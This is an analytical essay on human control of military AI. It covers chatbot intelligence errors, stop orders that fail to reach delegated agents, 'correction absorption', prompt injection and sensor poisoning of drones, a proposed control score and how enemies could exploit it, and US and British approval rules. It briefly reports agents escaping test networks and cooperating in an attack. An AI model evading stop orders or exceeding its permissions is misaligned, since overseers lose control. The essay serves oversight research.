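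A chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, and officials overruled it in time to prevent the US from seizing the ship. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's view that the danger was people making momentous decisions on false information. Nobody lost control of the chatbot, but the episode shows how a commander's approval can lose its value before the commander is involved. The second use of AI, to put the chatbot's guess into a standard report, was arguably worse than the first, because officers are used to trusting that format. A careful officer could have read the whole report without learning that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

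If that one claim had carried a label linking to the manifest, the first reader would have known what to check. Several officials told CNN that no single standard exists for verifying AI-generated information, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some said the technology was also pressuring analysts to produce intelligence faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. One said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

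Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, blames the choice of tool. In The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, he says that a chatbot "probably shouldn't have been used" in this way and that nobody had designed it for targeting. This explanation is fair to the makers of specialised targeting software, but it is less reassuring about the forces, which evidently launched aircraft on the basis of a general-purpose chatbot's output.

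### Mistakes that people make themselves

Armies also misidentify targets without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of bad map information. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian casualties by identifying targets better than people do. The Western Journal reports that he cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan, which attributed roughly half of those it examined to misidentification.

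In a more recent case, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American fighter jets returning from strikes in Yemen, having mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Task & Purpose reports that one jet was destroyed after its crew ejected and that a missile nearly hit the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that a supposed missile was now marked as friendly, and then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

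Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (The Washington Times, 2025). A person made that decision, but the failure was not purely human, because a modern cruiser is heavily automated. Better software might have recognised the jets.

It might also have made a different mistake, as the automated Patriot air defence system did when it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Work's figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not whether any current system would do better. Testing that would require giving people and software the same targets and comparing their errors.

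A faster pace of attack can also cancel out gains in accuracy. If software halved the share of targets that a force misidentified, but the force used it to attack twice as many targets a day, the number of mistaken attacks each day would stay the same. The Iran campaign reportedly more than doubled the tempo of the 2003 invasion, so the software would need to have cut the error rate by more than half to prevent an increase in daily mistakes. A force could keep using the software and use some of the time it saves to check targets.

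### Automated systems that react to each other

Two hostile air-defence networks might face each other across a strait. One detects a drone near the coast and turns on more radars. The other classifies this as preparation for an attack and readies its launchers, so the first moves its own launchers and requests permission to fire early. Each step follows rules that a commander approved. If each network needs ten seconds to detect and answer the other's last move, they will make twelve moves between them in the two minutes an officer might need to understand the first alert.

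At that point the officer has authority over her own network but not over the exchange. She could order the network to stand down, but the other side's launchers would be ready, so stopping only her side's system would be more dangerous than it was two minutes earlier.

There seems to be no public record of two armies' systems escalating a crisis in this way. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, describes a related failure within one side's group of drones. One drone behaves strangely because an enemy has compromised it. The drones around it respond defensively and become more resistant to correction, which makes them look strange to their own neighbours. The operator loses control of the whole group, even though each drone's response may be reasonable. Sahoo proposes that drones report strange behaviour to the operator and leave any defensive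 response to people.

That remedy works inside one force, but an enemy's drones won't report to the same operator. The pilots near the Gettysburg could at least tell the ship to stop over a radio circuit. Opposing forces would need a channel between them, and their commanders would have to trust it enough to wait for an answer. Sahoo also proposes international incident reporting, modelled on aviation, so that one country is less likely to mistake another's control failure for a deliberate attack.

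Researchers can study escalation by having language models play the leaders of opposing states in a war game. The game can show whether a model tends to escalate under given rules and whether a small change in its instructions alters that. It cannot give the probability of a real war, because the designers choose which options exist and destroying a fictional city has no real consequences. A fielded system would also have different instructions and permissions, and a person might decide whether to act on its advice. Military exercises would provide better evidence if the organisers recorded every time one side's system changed its posture in response to the other's without a human order.

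### Agents that keep working after the order to stop

In the fuel-convoy example, the duty officer's screen showed "suspended" while a second service went on changing the bookings. This can happen whenever an agent passes parts of a job to other agents or services, which may have their own accounts and queues. The officer's order stops the main agent, but the others continue because the order never reaches them, or because nobody made their work depend on the main agent still running.

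The Hugging Face incident came close to this. After the agents coordinating the attack stopped, some others continued until the next day. Nobody had ordered the coordinators to stop, so it was not a failed halt, but it suggests that a group of agents can keep going without its coordinators. OpenAI found later that month that the files agents leave behind can also outlast them.

An agent may also accept an order, make a new plan and end up doing much the same as before, which Sahoo calls "correction absorption". If the duty officer told the fuel agent to stop favouring one depot, it might acknowledge the order but keep sending the same trucks there, now labelling the fuel as emergency reserves. To notice, she would need to check where the trucks were going.

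Sahoo proposes limiting how much an agent can do before it must ask again. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (impossible to undo). The commander sets a budget, and the agent must pause when its scores add up to that amount. With a budget of 5, a fuel agent whose bookings scored 0.1 each would pause after 50 bookings. A group of agents also shares a budget, so that many small actions by different agents cannot add up unnoticed.

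The budget would help with delegation only if it counted the booking service's actions as well as the agent's. Before an operation, a unit could test whether a stop order also halts delegated work by stopping the main agent in a rehearsal and watching every account it can use. Any booking, message or payment that appears afterwards shows that the order did not stop everything.

### Units that cannot do without the system

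A unit starts using an AI system because it saves time. The staff who did the work by hand move to other jobs, and new arrivals learn only the software. Then the unit retires the system it replaced. If an officer then sees something alarming, she has to weigh that against the certainty that stopping the AI system will leave the unit unable to plan, get supplies or defend itself. She may well be right to keep it running, but it is hard to say she has much control over it.

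The large user numbers are poor evidence of such dependence. GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users sent only tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to TechRadar. That is at most about 75 per person, or three or four a week. Most of these people could probably stop using it tomorrow, but a targeting cell that handles hundreds of targets a day could not do the same with Maven, which has already replaced several older systems.

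The Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven and kept using the platform. This suggests that Maven depends less on any particular model than on the software that connects models to maps, sensors and weapons. However, replacing a supplier doesn't show whether the Pentagon could stop the work, since the work can continue with the new model.

Policy is pushing the military to adopt AI faster. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 that requires the forces to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and a board that can waive testing rules not set by statute. They think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but that the capacity to evaluate models has not grown to match. They note that the White House memorandum on controllability doesn't identify the office responsible for assurance or direct any money to it. They also expect operators to stop trusting models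 whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and to bypass them. A unit's staff could then be relying on something other than its official system.

The simplest way to measure how much a unit depends on an AI system is to switch the system off during an exercise and time how long the unit takes to do the job without it. If the commander refuses because an hour's interruption would do too much damage, that is also evidence of dependence.

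### False data from an enemy

An enemy can attack an AI system without breaking into it, by placing decoys where drones will photograph them, sending false signals to sensors, or hiding instructions in a document that an agent will read (prompt injection). An enemy with access to the training data can also teach the model something false before any unit receives it (data poisoning). In each case, the operators may give correct orders to a system that appears to be working normally and still get the result the enemy wants.

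In an invented example from Sahoo, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target nearby. Three drones accept it. The commander tells all the drones to ignore the target, but one has gathered more apparent evidence from the same false source and moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target and has it rebuild them from sources she has verified. Control recovers within 22 minutes of the false data's arrival.

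The example depends on the drones recording which source supports each belief. These records let the commander see when three drones that agree all rely on one sensor feed, which is the best early sign of this kind of attack. Otherwise, she could mistake their agreement for three separate pieces of evidence. Even with the records, she must first suspect the feed, and the reset could do harm if she is wrong. Sahoo warns that an enemy could fake signs of contamination to make a force discard accurate information.

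Tyler Saltsman, whose company EdgeRunner sells military AI that runs without an internet connection, argues in The Western Journal for smaller models trained for particular missions. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also favours sealed systems with narrow tasks and warns that an internet connection could give attackers a way in. Sealing the model would remove some routes of attack but would not help much against decoys, since a drone still needs to observe its surroundings to be useful.

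The chatbot in the case of the Chinese ship drew partly on public information, which almost anyone can add to or alter. There is no sign that an enemy deceived the analyst, but if an honest mistake about a manifest could bring troops to the point of boarding a ship, a forged manifest might too.

### A score for how much control remains

Sahoo argues that human control rises and falls during an operation and that commanders should measure it continuously, whereas most policy treats it as either present or absent. *The Controllability Trap* describes six ways in which control over an agent can fail and gives a measure for each, from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

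| Failure | What happens | What the measure tracks | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the officer who gave it | Match between intended and actual meaning | 0.7 |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes its behaviour | Actual change divided by intended change | 0.6 |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | Largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's | 0.6 |
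| Commitment irreversibility | Many small actions add up to something nobody can undo | Share of the irreversibility budget left | 0.3 |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Time since they last confirmed it | 0.5 |
| Cascade severance | Agents react to one another and the operator loses the group | Share of agents that respond and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

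The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

A system that does well on five measures and gets 0.3 on the sixth therefore has an overall score of 0.3. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks on the agents more often. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, they need permission for each action, and below 0.2, they enter a preset safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so the agents cannot avoid them by arguing.

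Sahoo does not report testing the score on any real system. The only demonstration is the river crossing, and Sahoo chose all the numbers in it. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need to be calibrated through experiments and that operators may struggle with the extra work.

In the example, the overall score falls to 0.58 when one drone carries out only 40% of the correction. This value comes entirely from the belief measure, although Sahoo takes it as proof that the score reflects both the false belief and the ignored order. Because the overall score is simply the lowest of the individual measures, it would have been 0.58 even if the drone had obeyed completely.

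The ignored order itself counts as 0.67, which is above the alert level. Sahoo gets this figure by dividing the drone's 0.40 by a pass mark of 0.6, but elsewhere in the example uses the same ratio in the score without dividing it. Without the division, the score here would have been 0.40, on the border of the level at which drones need permission for every action.

The irreversibility measure has the opposite fault, because it can penalize an agent when nothing has gone wrong. An agent that uses more than 40% of its budget will score below 0.6, even if it uses the budget exactly as the commander intended. It would then lose the right to take irreversible actions, and Sahoo's rules would require a formal incident review.

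Other measures would be hard to take in combat. Comparing an agent's understanding of an order with the intended meaning requires someone to have written that meaning down. Testers can do this for a set of standard orders, but an officer under fire will not do it for a new one. The belief measure also requires the officer to state how confident she is in each important judgement.

Some of the parts look useful for units to adopt without the combined score, such as the irreversibility budget or Sahoo's "control probes", small harmless orders that test whether an agent still obeys. An enemy could also exploit the combined score, because false data that pushed it below 0.4 would take drones out of a fight without a shot being fired. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits, but a commander would then have to plan an operation without knowing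 exactly when her own drones would stop.

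## Who approves a system and who accepts its risk

Four of the Pentagon's most senior officials may have to approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, two of them twice, before an American unit may use it. A language model that plans fuel deliveries needs none of those approvals, even if one of its mistakes could kill as many people.

Approval is permission to develop or field a system. Risk acceptance is a named official's formal decision to tolerate the danger that remains after safety work. Different people often make these two decisions. A system can have a budget, a contract and a network connection before anyone has accepted the risk that it will kill someone by mistake.

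An invented example shows how the rules work together. An air base wants a gun that finds and shoots down small drones by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The worst hazard is that the gun fires on a friendly helicopter.

### The senior review

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The gun fits this definition even though its operator can override it. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon must pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding.

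| Review | Officials who must all approve | Examples of what they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves people appropriate judgement over the use of force; the weapon keeps to a set time and area, or else stops or asks the operator; test plans exist; lawyers have done a preliminary review |
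| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests covered realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures; engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly; operators have clear procedures for switching functions off; someone is monitoring for changes in its data and use; lawyers have done a full review |

The first review comes fairly late in a project. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase. According to Breaking Defense, that phase includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. A military agent could therefore escape from a test network, as OpenAI's agent did, before any of the four officials had to review the project.

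Later changes can also avoid review. A modified weapon has to go back to the senior officials only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The service that owns the weapon can ask a Pentagon working group whether a change goes that far, but it may never ask if it considers the update minor. This is hard to judge with AI, because a new model can behave differently in ways nobody has listed, even if its stated mission stays the same. The directive offers some protection by requiring testers to check that changes have not weakened critical safety features. It is unclear how well these checks can work when the Pentagon wants new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

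### The exemptions

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
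- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers

The air base's gun falls under the second exemption. This makes sense because nobody can approve each shot when dozens of drones arrive at once, and navies have used automatic defences against missiles for decades. However, the exemption depends on the gun's intended targets, and the hazard is that it attacks something else.

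Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, worried more about the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, which the Pentagon added in 2023. He told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. A robot dog that carried supplies could have an automatic cannon without senior approval and could then fight any tanks it met, which are equipment but have people inside.

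The 2023 text also extended the exemption for bases to networked weapons located away from the installation they defend. Breaking Defense interprets this as allowing a weapon to keep firing when its network fails and no supervisor can see what it is doing. That seems open to argument, because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. If the link is down and nobody is on site, the weapon no longer fits that definition very well. But no official has to rule on this before a unit fields the weapon.

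The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires programmes to record why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before development and again before fielding. For the gun, that record might be the only explanation of why none of the four senior officials reviewed it.

### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. Only the four officials whose approval would otherwise be required can request the waiver. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver and prescribes no substitute for the senior review.

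Congress requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and estimate how long it will last, but the secretary can put details in a classified annex. The committees learn of the waiver afterwards, when the weapon may already be in use. They also may not be able to rely on getting the notice. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has disputed Congress's power to impose some limits in the 2026 act, or refused to follow them.

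Almost nothing is public about how the Pentagon has used the review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the Pentagon had waived it every time. By January 2023 officials were telling campaigners that they could not comment on specific weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that senior officials have still not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. The defense secretary must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, so some members may know more. Outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped or delayed a weapon.

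### What the directive leaves out

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, to unarmed vehicles or to anything that operates in cyberspace. The cyberspace exclusion is important here because the best-documented escapes of 2026 all involved agents that were supposed to be hacking something. If the Pentagon built its own hacking agent, the directive would not require anyone to sign off on it.

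The fuel-convoy agent is also outside the directive, and Maven probably is too. Even if Maven counted as part of the weapons it sends to a target, it would still be semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects each target. The directive allows software to find and prioritize targets and suggest when to fire, provided the operator controls the final selection. It sets no minimum time for that decision, so the system stays exempt even if an officer approves a target every 17 seconds, although her approval may mean very little.

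This line will become harder to draw. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. At present a human starts an action, but the doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors it. A weapon that fired unless an officer objected would be an autonomous weapon under the directive and would need a senior review or an exemption. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions, because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

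Software that is not a weapon still goes through other approvals. It normally needs an authority to operate, in which an official accepts the cybersecurity risk of connecting it to a military network. A new instruction on software development, which took effect on 8 September 2026, makes developers fully accountable for code that AI writes for them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety, and that projects must record which models they used. These controls on how people build and connect software are sensible, but an official could apply all of them to the fuel agent without asking whether it might strand a battalion.

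### An update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that defines controllability, and gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December no new text appeared to be public. An unpublished version may exist, because the law requires the secretary to tell the defense committees about changes to the directive, but not the public. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best guide to who approves a system.

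A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the short deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had analysed the risks of a change. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American forces, and how it would prevent the same error when decision-support software recommends targets, which the 2023 text hardly covers. He was concerned that a rushed update would remove safeguards. But an update could also extend the review to systems like Maven, and the order to review the directive every year could help it keep up with the technology.

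Hegseth can rewrite the directive because it is Pentagon policy, not law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would put the senior review into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill in mid-November.

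### Commanders stay accountable, but for what?

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 calls accountability "a central pillar" of AI adoption. Under the memorandum, commanders, directors and heads of agencies "remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command. This may not settle who is responsible when a system goes wrong.

The sentence makes these people accountable only for "these obligations", which in that paragraph concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. (Even on these, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.) The requirement that systems be reliable and controllable is in a different paragraph and falls on "the national security enterprise", which means every agency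 with a national security role. A commander whose gun shoots down a helicopter would no doubt answer for it under ordinary military rules. NSPM-11 adds little to that, and it doesn't name anyone who must certify beforehand that the gun is controllable.

This is why Kane and Chaudhry object that no office is responsible for assurance, the work of showing that a system deserves trust. The White House did give the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. These officials have to write the rules, but nobody has to apply them to a particular system and sign the result.

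The memorandum is much stricter about approving exceptions when it deals with suppliers. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make an exception for at most a year, and must personally report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The deputy secretary's waiver for an autonomous weapon has no such expiry date, though it would be easy to add one.

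### When a refusal needs a written reason

Other rules make approval easier. The Barrier Removal Board, which Kane and Chaudhry describe, can waive testing rules not set by statute. Much of what protects a project from haste, including Directive 3000.09 itself, is not in statute. Only the deputy secretary can grant a waiver under the directive, so the board presumably cannot cancel a senior review. But it might waive a test that the reviewers would have relied on. The defense committees might never hear about that waiver, because Congress's reporting rule covers waivers "under" the directive.

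Hegseth went further for counter-drone systems. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memo on speeding up their approval, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out its main rules. If the base commander asks for the gun and a safety official wants to refuse because of the helicopters, the official must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's hub for counter-drone work. If the official doesn't answer for 30 days, the commander must notify Hegseth's office. A service that has already reviewed the gun for the same use cannot repeat the safety review unless a material change has created a new risk. Lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

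Hegseth issued a corrected version of his counter-drone guidance on 5 November. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction also routes legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel.

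There is a good case for much of this. Unknown drones have been flying over American bases, and an official who leaves a request unanswered for months is also making a decision that could get people killed. The memo assigns each obstacle an owner and a deadline, which were missing in the fuel-convoy example. The department's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo does not authorise any compromise of public or service members' safety.

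A refusal goes to a task force whose purpose is to get these systems into use, while an approval attracts no such attention. A junior official with doubts about the helicopters will know that refusing brings a call from the secretary's office. The ban on repeated reviews could also hide differences between two places. Tests of the gun on an empty desert range are little guide to how it would perform at a busy runway, but somebody still has to notice that these are two different uses and be willing to argue the point. Hegseth could correct most of the imbalance between refusals and approvals by requiring officials to sign a reason for approvals too, including the worst thing that could happen and why they think it tolerable.

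The memo also tells officials to grant interim approval when tests indicate "low or manageable" risk. The Pentagon's standard risk classification has no "manageable" level.

### How the Pentagon grades a hazard

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", rather than eliminate them. For safety engineering, it refers them to MIL-STD-882E, a military standard that also covers systems other than weapons. The Pentagon published this edition in 2012 and amended it in 2023, and no full replacement appears to be public.

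Engineers list each hazard and judge how severe the result could be. A catastrophic hazard could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible serious environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical hazard could cause, for example, a permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. A marginal hazard could cause an injury that keeps someone off work for a day or more, and the results of a negligible hazard would be less serious. The engineers then estimate how likely the result is over the life of one item, with any safety measures in place. The probabilities below are examples from the standard's appendix, and a programme can adapt them.

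| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

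The risk level determines who has to sign to accept the risk. Under the Pentagon's acquisition policy, the service's acquisition chief, usually an assistant secretary, accepts High risks. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts Serious risks, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low risks. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the future users must also agree.

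A High rating does not forbid anything. It only sends the decision to someone more senior, who can accept the risk and go ahead. The programme manager has an obvious interest in a lower rating because he could then sign the form himself. (Whether such decisions should belong to someone outside the programme is a question for the discussion of who should be able to stop a project.)

The standard is useful in two places where Directive 3000.09 is weak. An official must accept a known risk before a test exposes people to it, so they may have to sign long before formal development. An official must also formally accept the new risk if engineers discover a new hazard in a fielded system or find that a known one is worse than they thought. This is the closest the American rules come to requiring an explicit decision to continue, but it works only for hazards that someone has recognised and written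 down. OpenAI's staff saw a message board and a software flaw in early July, but nobody would have known to record the risk that agents would cooperate in an attack on another company.

The acquisition reform of November 2025 has made it less clear who signs for a system's risks. Hegseth replaced program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who have more authority over their programmes and orders to deliver faster. They presumably inherit the power to accept Serious risks. Uncrewed systems now have a portfolio manager who, going by the title, reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. It is unclear whether a service's acquisition chief would still sign for a High risk in those systems.

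The planned Autonomous Warfare Command adds to the confusion, because the Pentagon wants it to have buying powers like those of a service. Its planners were due to discuss these powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. According to their memo, reported by Vincent, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The 2023 directive makes the services and Special Operations Command responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons and submitting them for review. Someone would need to give the new command that duty along with the money.

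### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose testers fly friendly aircraft past the gun 3,000 times and it never fires at one. The official still needs to know how high the failure rate could be, even though this result is reassuring for many purposes.

If the gun fails on a share *p* of passes, and each pass is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

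(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 passes, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If 1,000 friendly aircraft pass the gun during its life, which could be a few weeks at a busy base, the chance of at least one mistaken attack at that rate is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This is far above 1 in 10, so the probability is Frequent. Shooting down a helicopter is catastrophic, so the risk is High.

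The 95% bound is arguably pessimistic, and the standard does not require anyone to use it. The true failure rate might be one in a million, or even zero. But the rating is still Frequent under a more neutral calculation that starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. On that assumption, 3,000 clean passes leave about a 25% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000.

More testing of the same kind won't solve the problem either. To reduce the risk from High to Serious, the lifetime probability has to fall below 1 in 1,000, and the failure rate per pass below 1 in a million. By the same formula, that takes about three million clean passes, or nearly six years of testing at one pass a minute, day and night. A Medium rating would take three billion passes. Promising to use the gun only ten times before another review wouldn't lower the rating either, because the upper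 bound for ten passes is about 1%, and a catastrophic hazard is rated High at 1 in 1,000 or above.

Real failures of AI systems can be so rare that such a test misses them. In hacking tests, Anthropic's models reached real systems in about 1 run in 23,500. That rate wouldn't transfer to a gun or a fuel planner, but if a military agent misbehaved as often, a test of 3,000 runs would have an 88% chance of finding nothing. Over 1,000 tasks, the agent would still have about a 4% chance of misbehaving at least once.

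The formula also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Three thousand passes by the same helicopter in good weather are closer to one test repeated than to 3,000 independent ones. An enemy can look for a case the testers missed, and the failure rate in tests doesn't predict how the system will perform in that situation. If the supplier replaces the model, earlier test results count only to the extent that someone can show the new model behaves the same way.

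### What else could lower the risk

The best option is to remove the hazard. Mechanical stops could prevent the gun from pointing at the helicopters' approach path, so that no software error could make it fire in that direction. The stops would reduce protection, because drones might approach the same way. Replacing the gun with a jammer would make a mistake less severe, although jamming near a runway is also dangerous.

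A separate lock is another possibility. Say a simple circuit blocks the trigger whenever it receives a friendly aircraft's identification signal. Engineers could test this circuit 30,000 times on a bench, and if it never failed, the bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 10,000. A helicopter would be in danger only if the software and the lock failed together:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million per pass

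Over 1,000 passes, that is a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is Remote, so the risk drops from High to Serious. The confidence is a little lower than 95%, because both bounds have to hold. The calculation also requires the two failures to be independent. If the software also uses the identification signal to recognise friendly aircraft, a broken transmitter on a helicopter will cause both failures. Multiplying the probabilities would then be invalid, and the real risk would depend mostly on how often transmitters break.

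The operator is a weaker safeguard than she appears to be in the diagram. MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures and training last among ways to reduce risk, below design changes, built-in safety devices and warnings. An operator who has watched the gun behave correctly for weeks and has two seconds to stop it will probably miss a rare mistake.

The programme could also mount the gun at the base without ammunition and record when it would have fired. If 100 aircraft pass each day, a year of recording would cover 36,500 passes, with real weather, pilots and faults. That is far fewer than three million, but it's better evidence than the same number of staged flights. It would also show where the software makes mistakes, so that engineers could test those situations more often.

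MIL-STD-882E states that engineers cannot get the failure probability of a software function from historical data as they can for a mechanical part. It therefore grades software by how much control it has and how severe a failure could be. For software with autonomous control over a catastrophic hazard, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run safety-specific tests. If they don't do this work, the programme must treat the software's contribution to risk as High.

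That rule is sensible for conventional programs, where an engineer can follow the code and see what would make the gun fire. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that it learned in training, and reading them one by one reveals almost nothing. Interpretability research may eventually help. For now, the most convincing argument for a lower rating is usually a simple safeguard that sits outside the AI and that engineers can understand completely. Where no such safeguard is possible, the rating should be High, and a senior official should have to sign for it.

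### The British approach

The British Ministry of Defence published its rules for AI in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. They apply across the ministry's work, so they cover fuel-planning software and intelligence chatbots as well as autonomous guns. Teams must consider ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and riskier systems get closer scrutiny. Unlike American officials, British officials don't have to decide whether a system is a weapon before they know who should review it.

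JSP 936 also requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees whether their AI follows the ministry's ethical principles. One of those principles is that human responsibility for an AI system, and the means of human control over it, must be clear. An American fuel planner has a programme manager, a commander and a cybersecurity official, but nobody with quite this job. One senior officer may have to cover many projects, though, and will depend on what each team reports.

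The officer does not replace the people responsible for safety. In British military aviation, for instance, a "duty holder" in the chain of command is personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command, and must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In the United States, responsibility for accepting risk lies mainly with the officials who buy the system, and the users' representative agrees to the more serious risks. The British duty holder is responsible for the people who will fly the aircraft, and so has more reason to worry about an accident than about a late delivery.

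"As low as reasonably practicable" is also a stricter test than "acceptable". If a cheap lock would stop the gun from firing at helicopters, a British officer would need a good reason to leave it off, even if the risk seemed tolerable without it. But when engineers cannot eliminate a risk, MIL-STD-882E calls for reducing it as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, so the difference may be smaller in practice than the wording suggests. Officials cannot work out from either set of rules how often a new model will fail. Like Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 is a department's own policy, and the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament.

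## Reviewing the record of what the system did

An official who accepts a system's risk before fielding relies mostly on test results. Once a unit is using the system, its operating record provides better evidence. This record is the stored video, audio, sensor data, messages and logs that show what the system and its operators did. A reviewing official has to read it and notice when the system behaves worse than the tests suggested. In an American programme, she might be a tester, a safety engineer or an officer on the commander's staff. She has to know what to record, keep the record safe, choose which parts to read, and get any finding to a person with halt authority, the recognised power to stop the system.

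The person reviewing the record can do most of this work well and still fail at the last step. In February 1991, the US Army had data showing a fault in its Patriot air defence system two weeks before that fault contributed to the deaths of 28 soldiers.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

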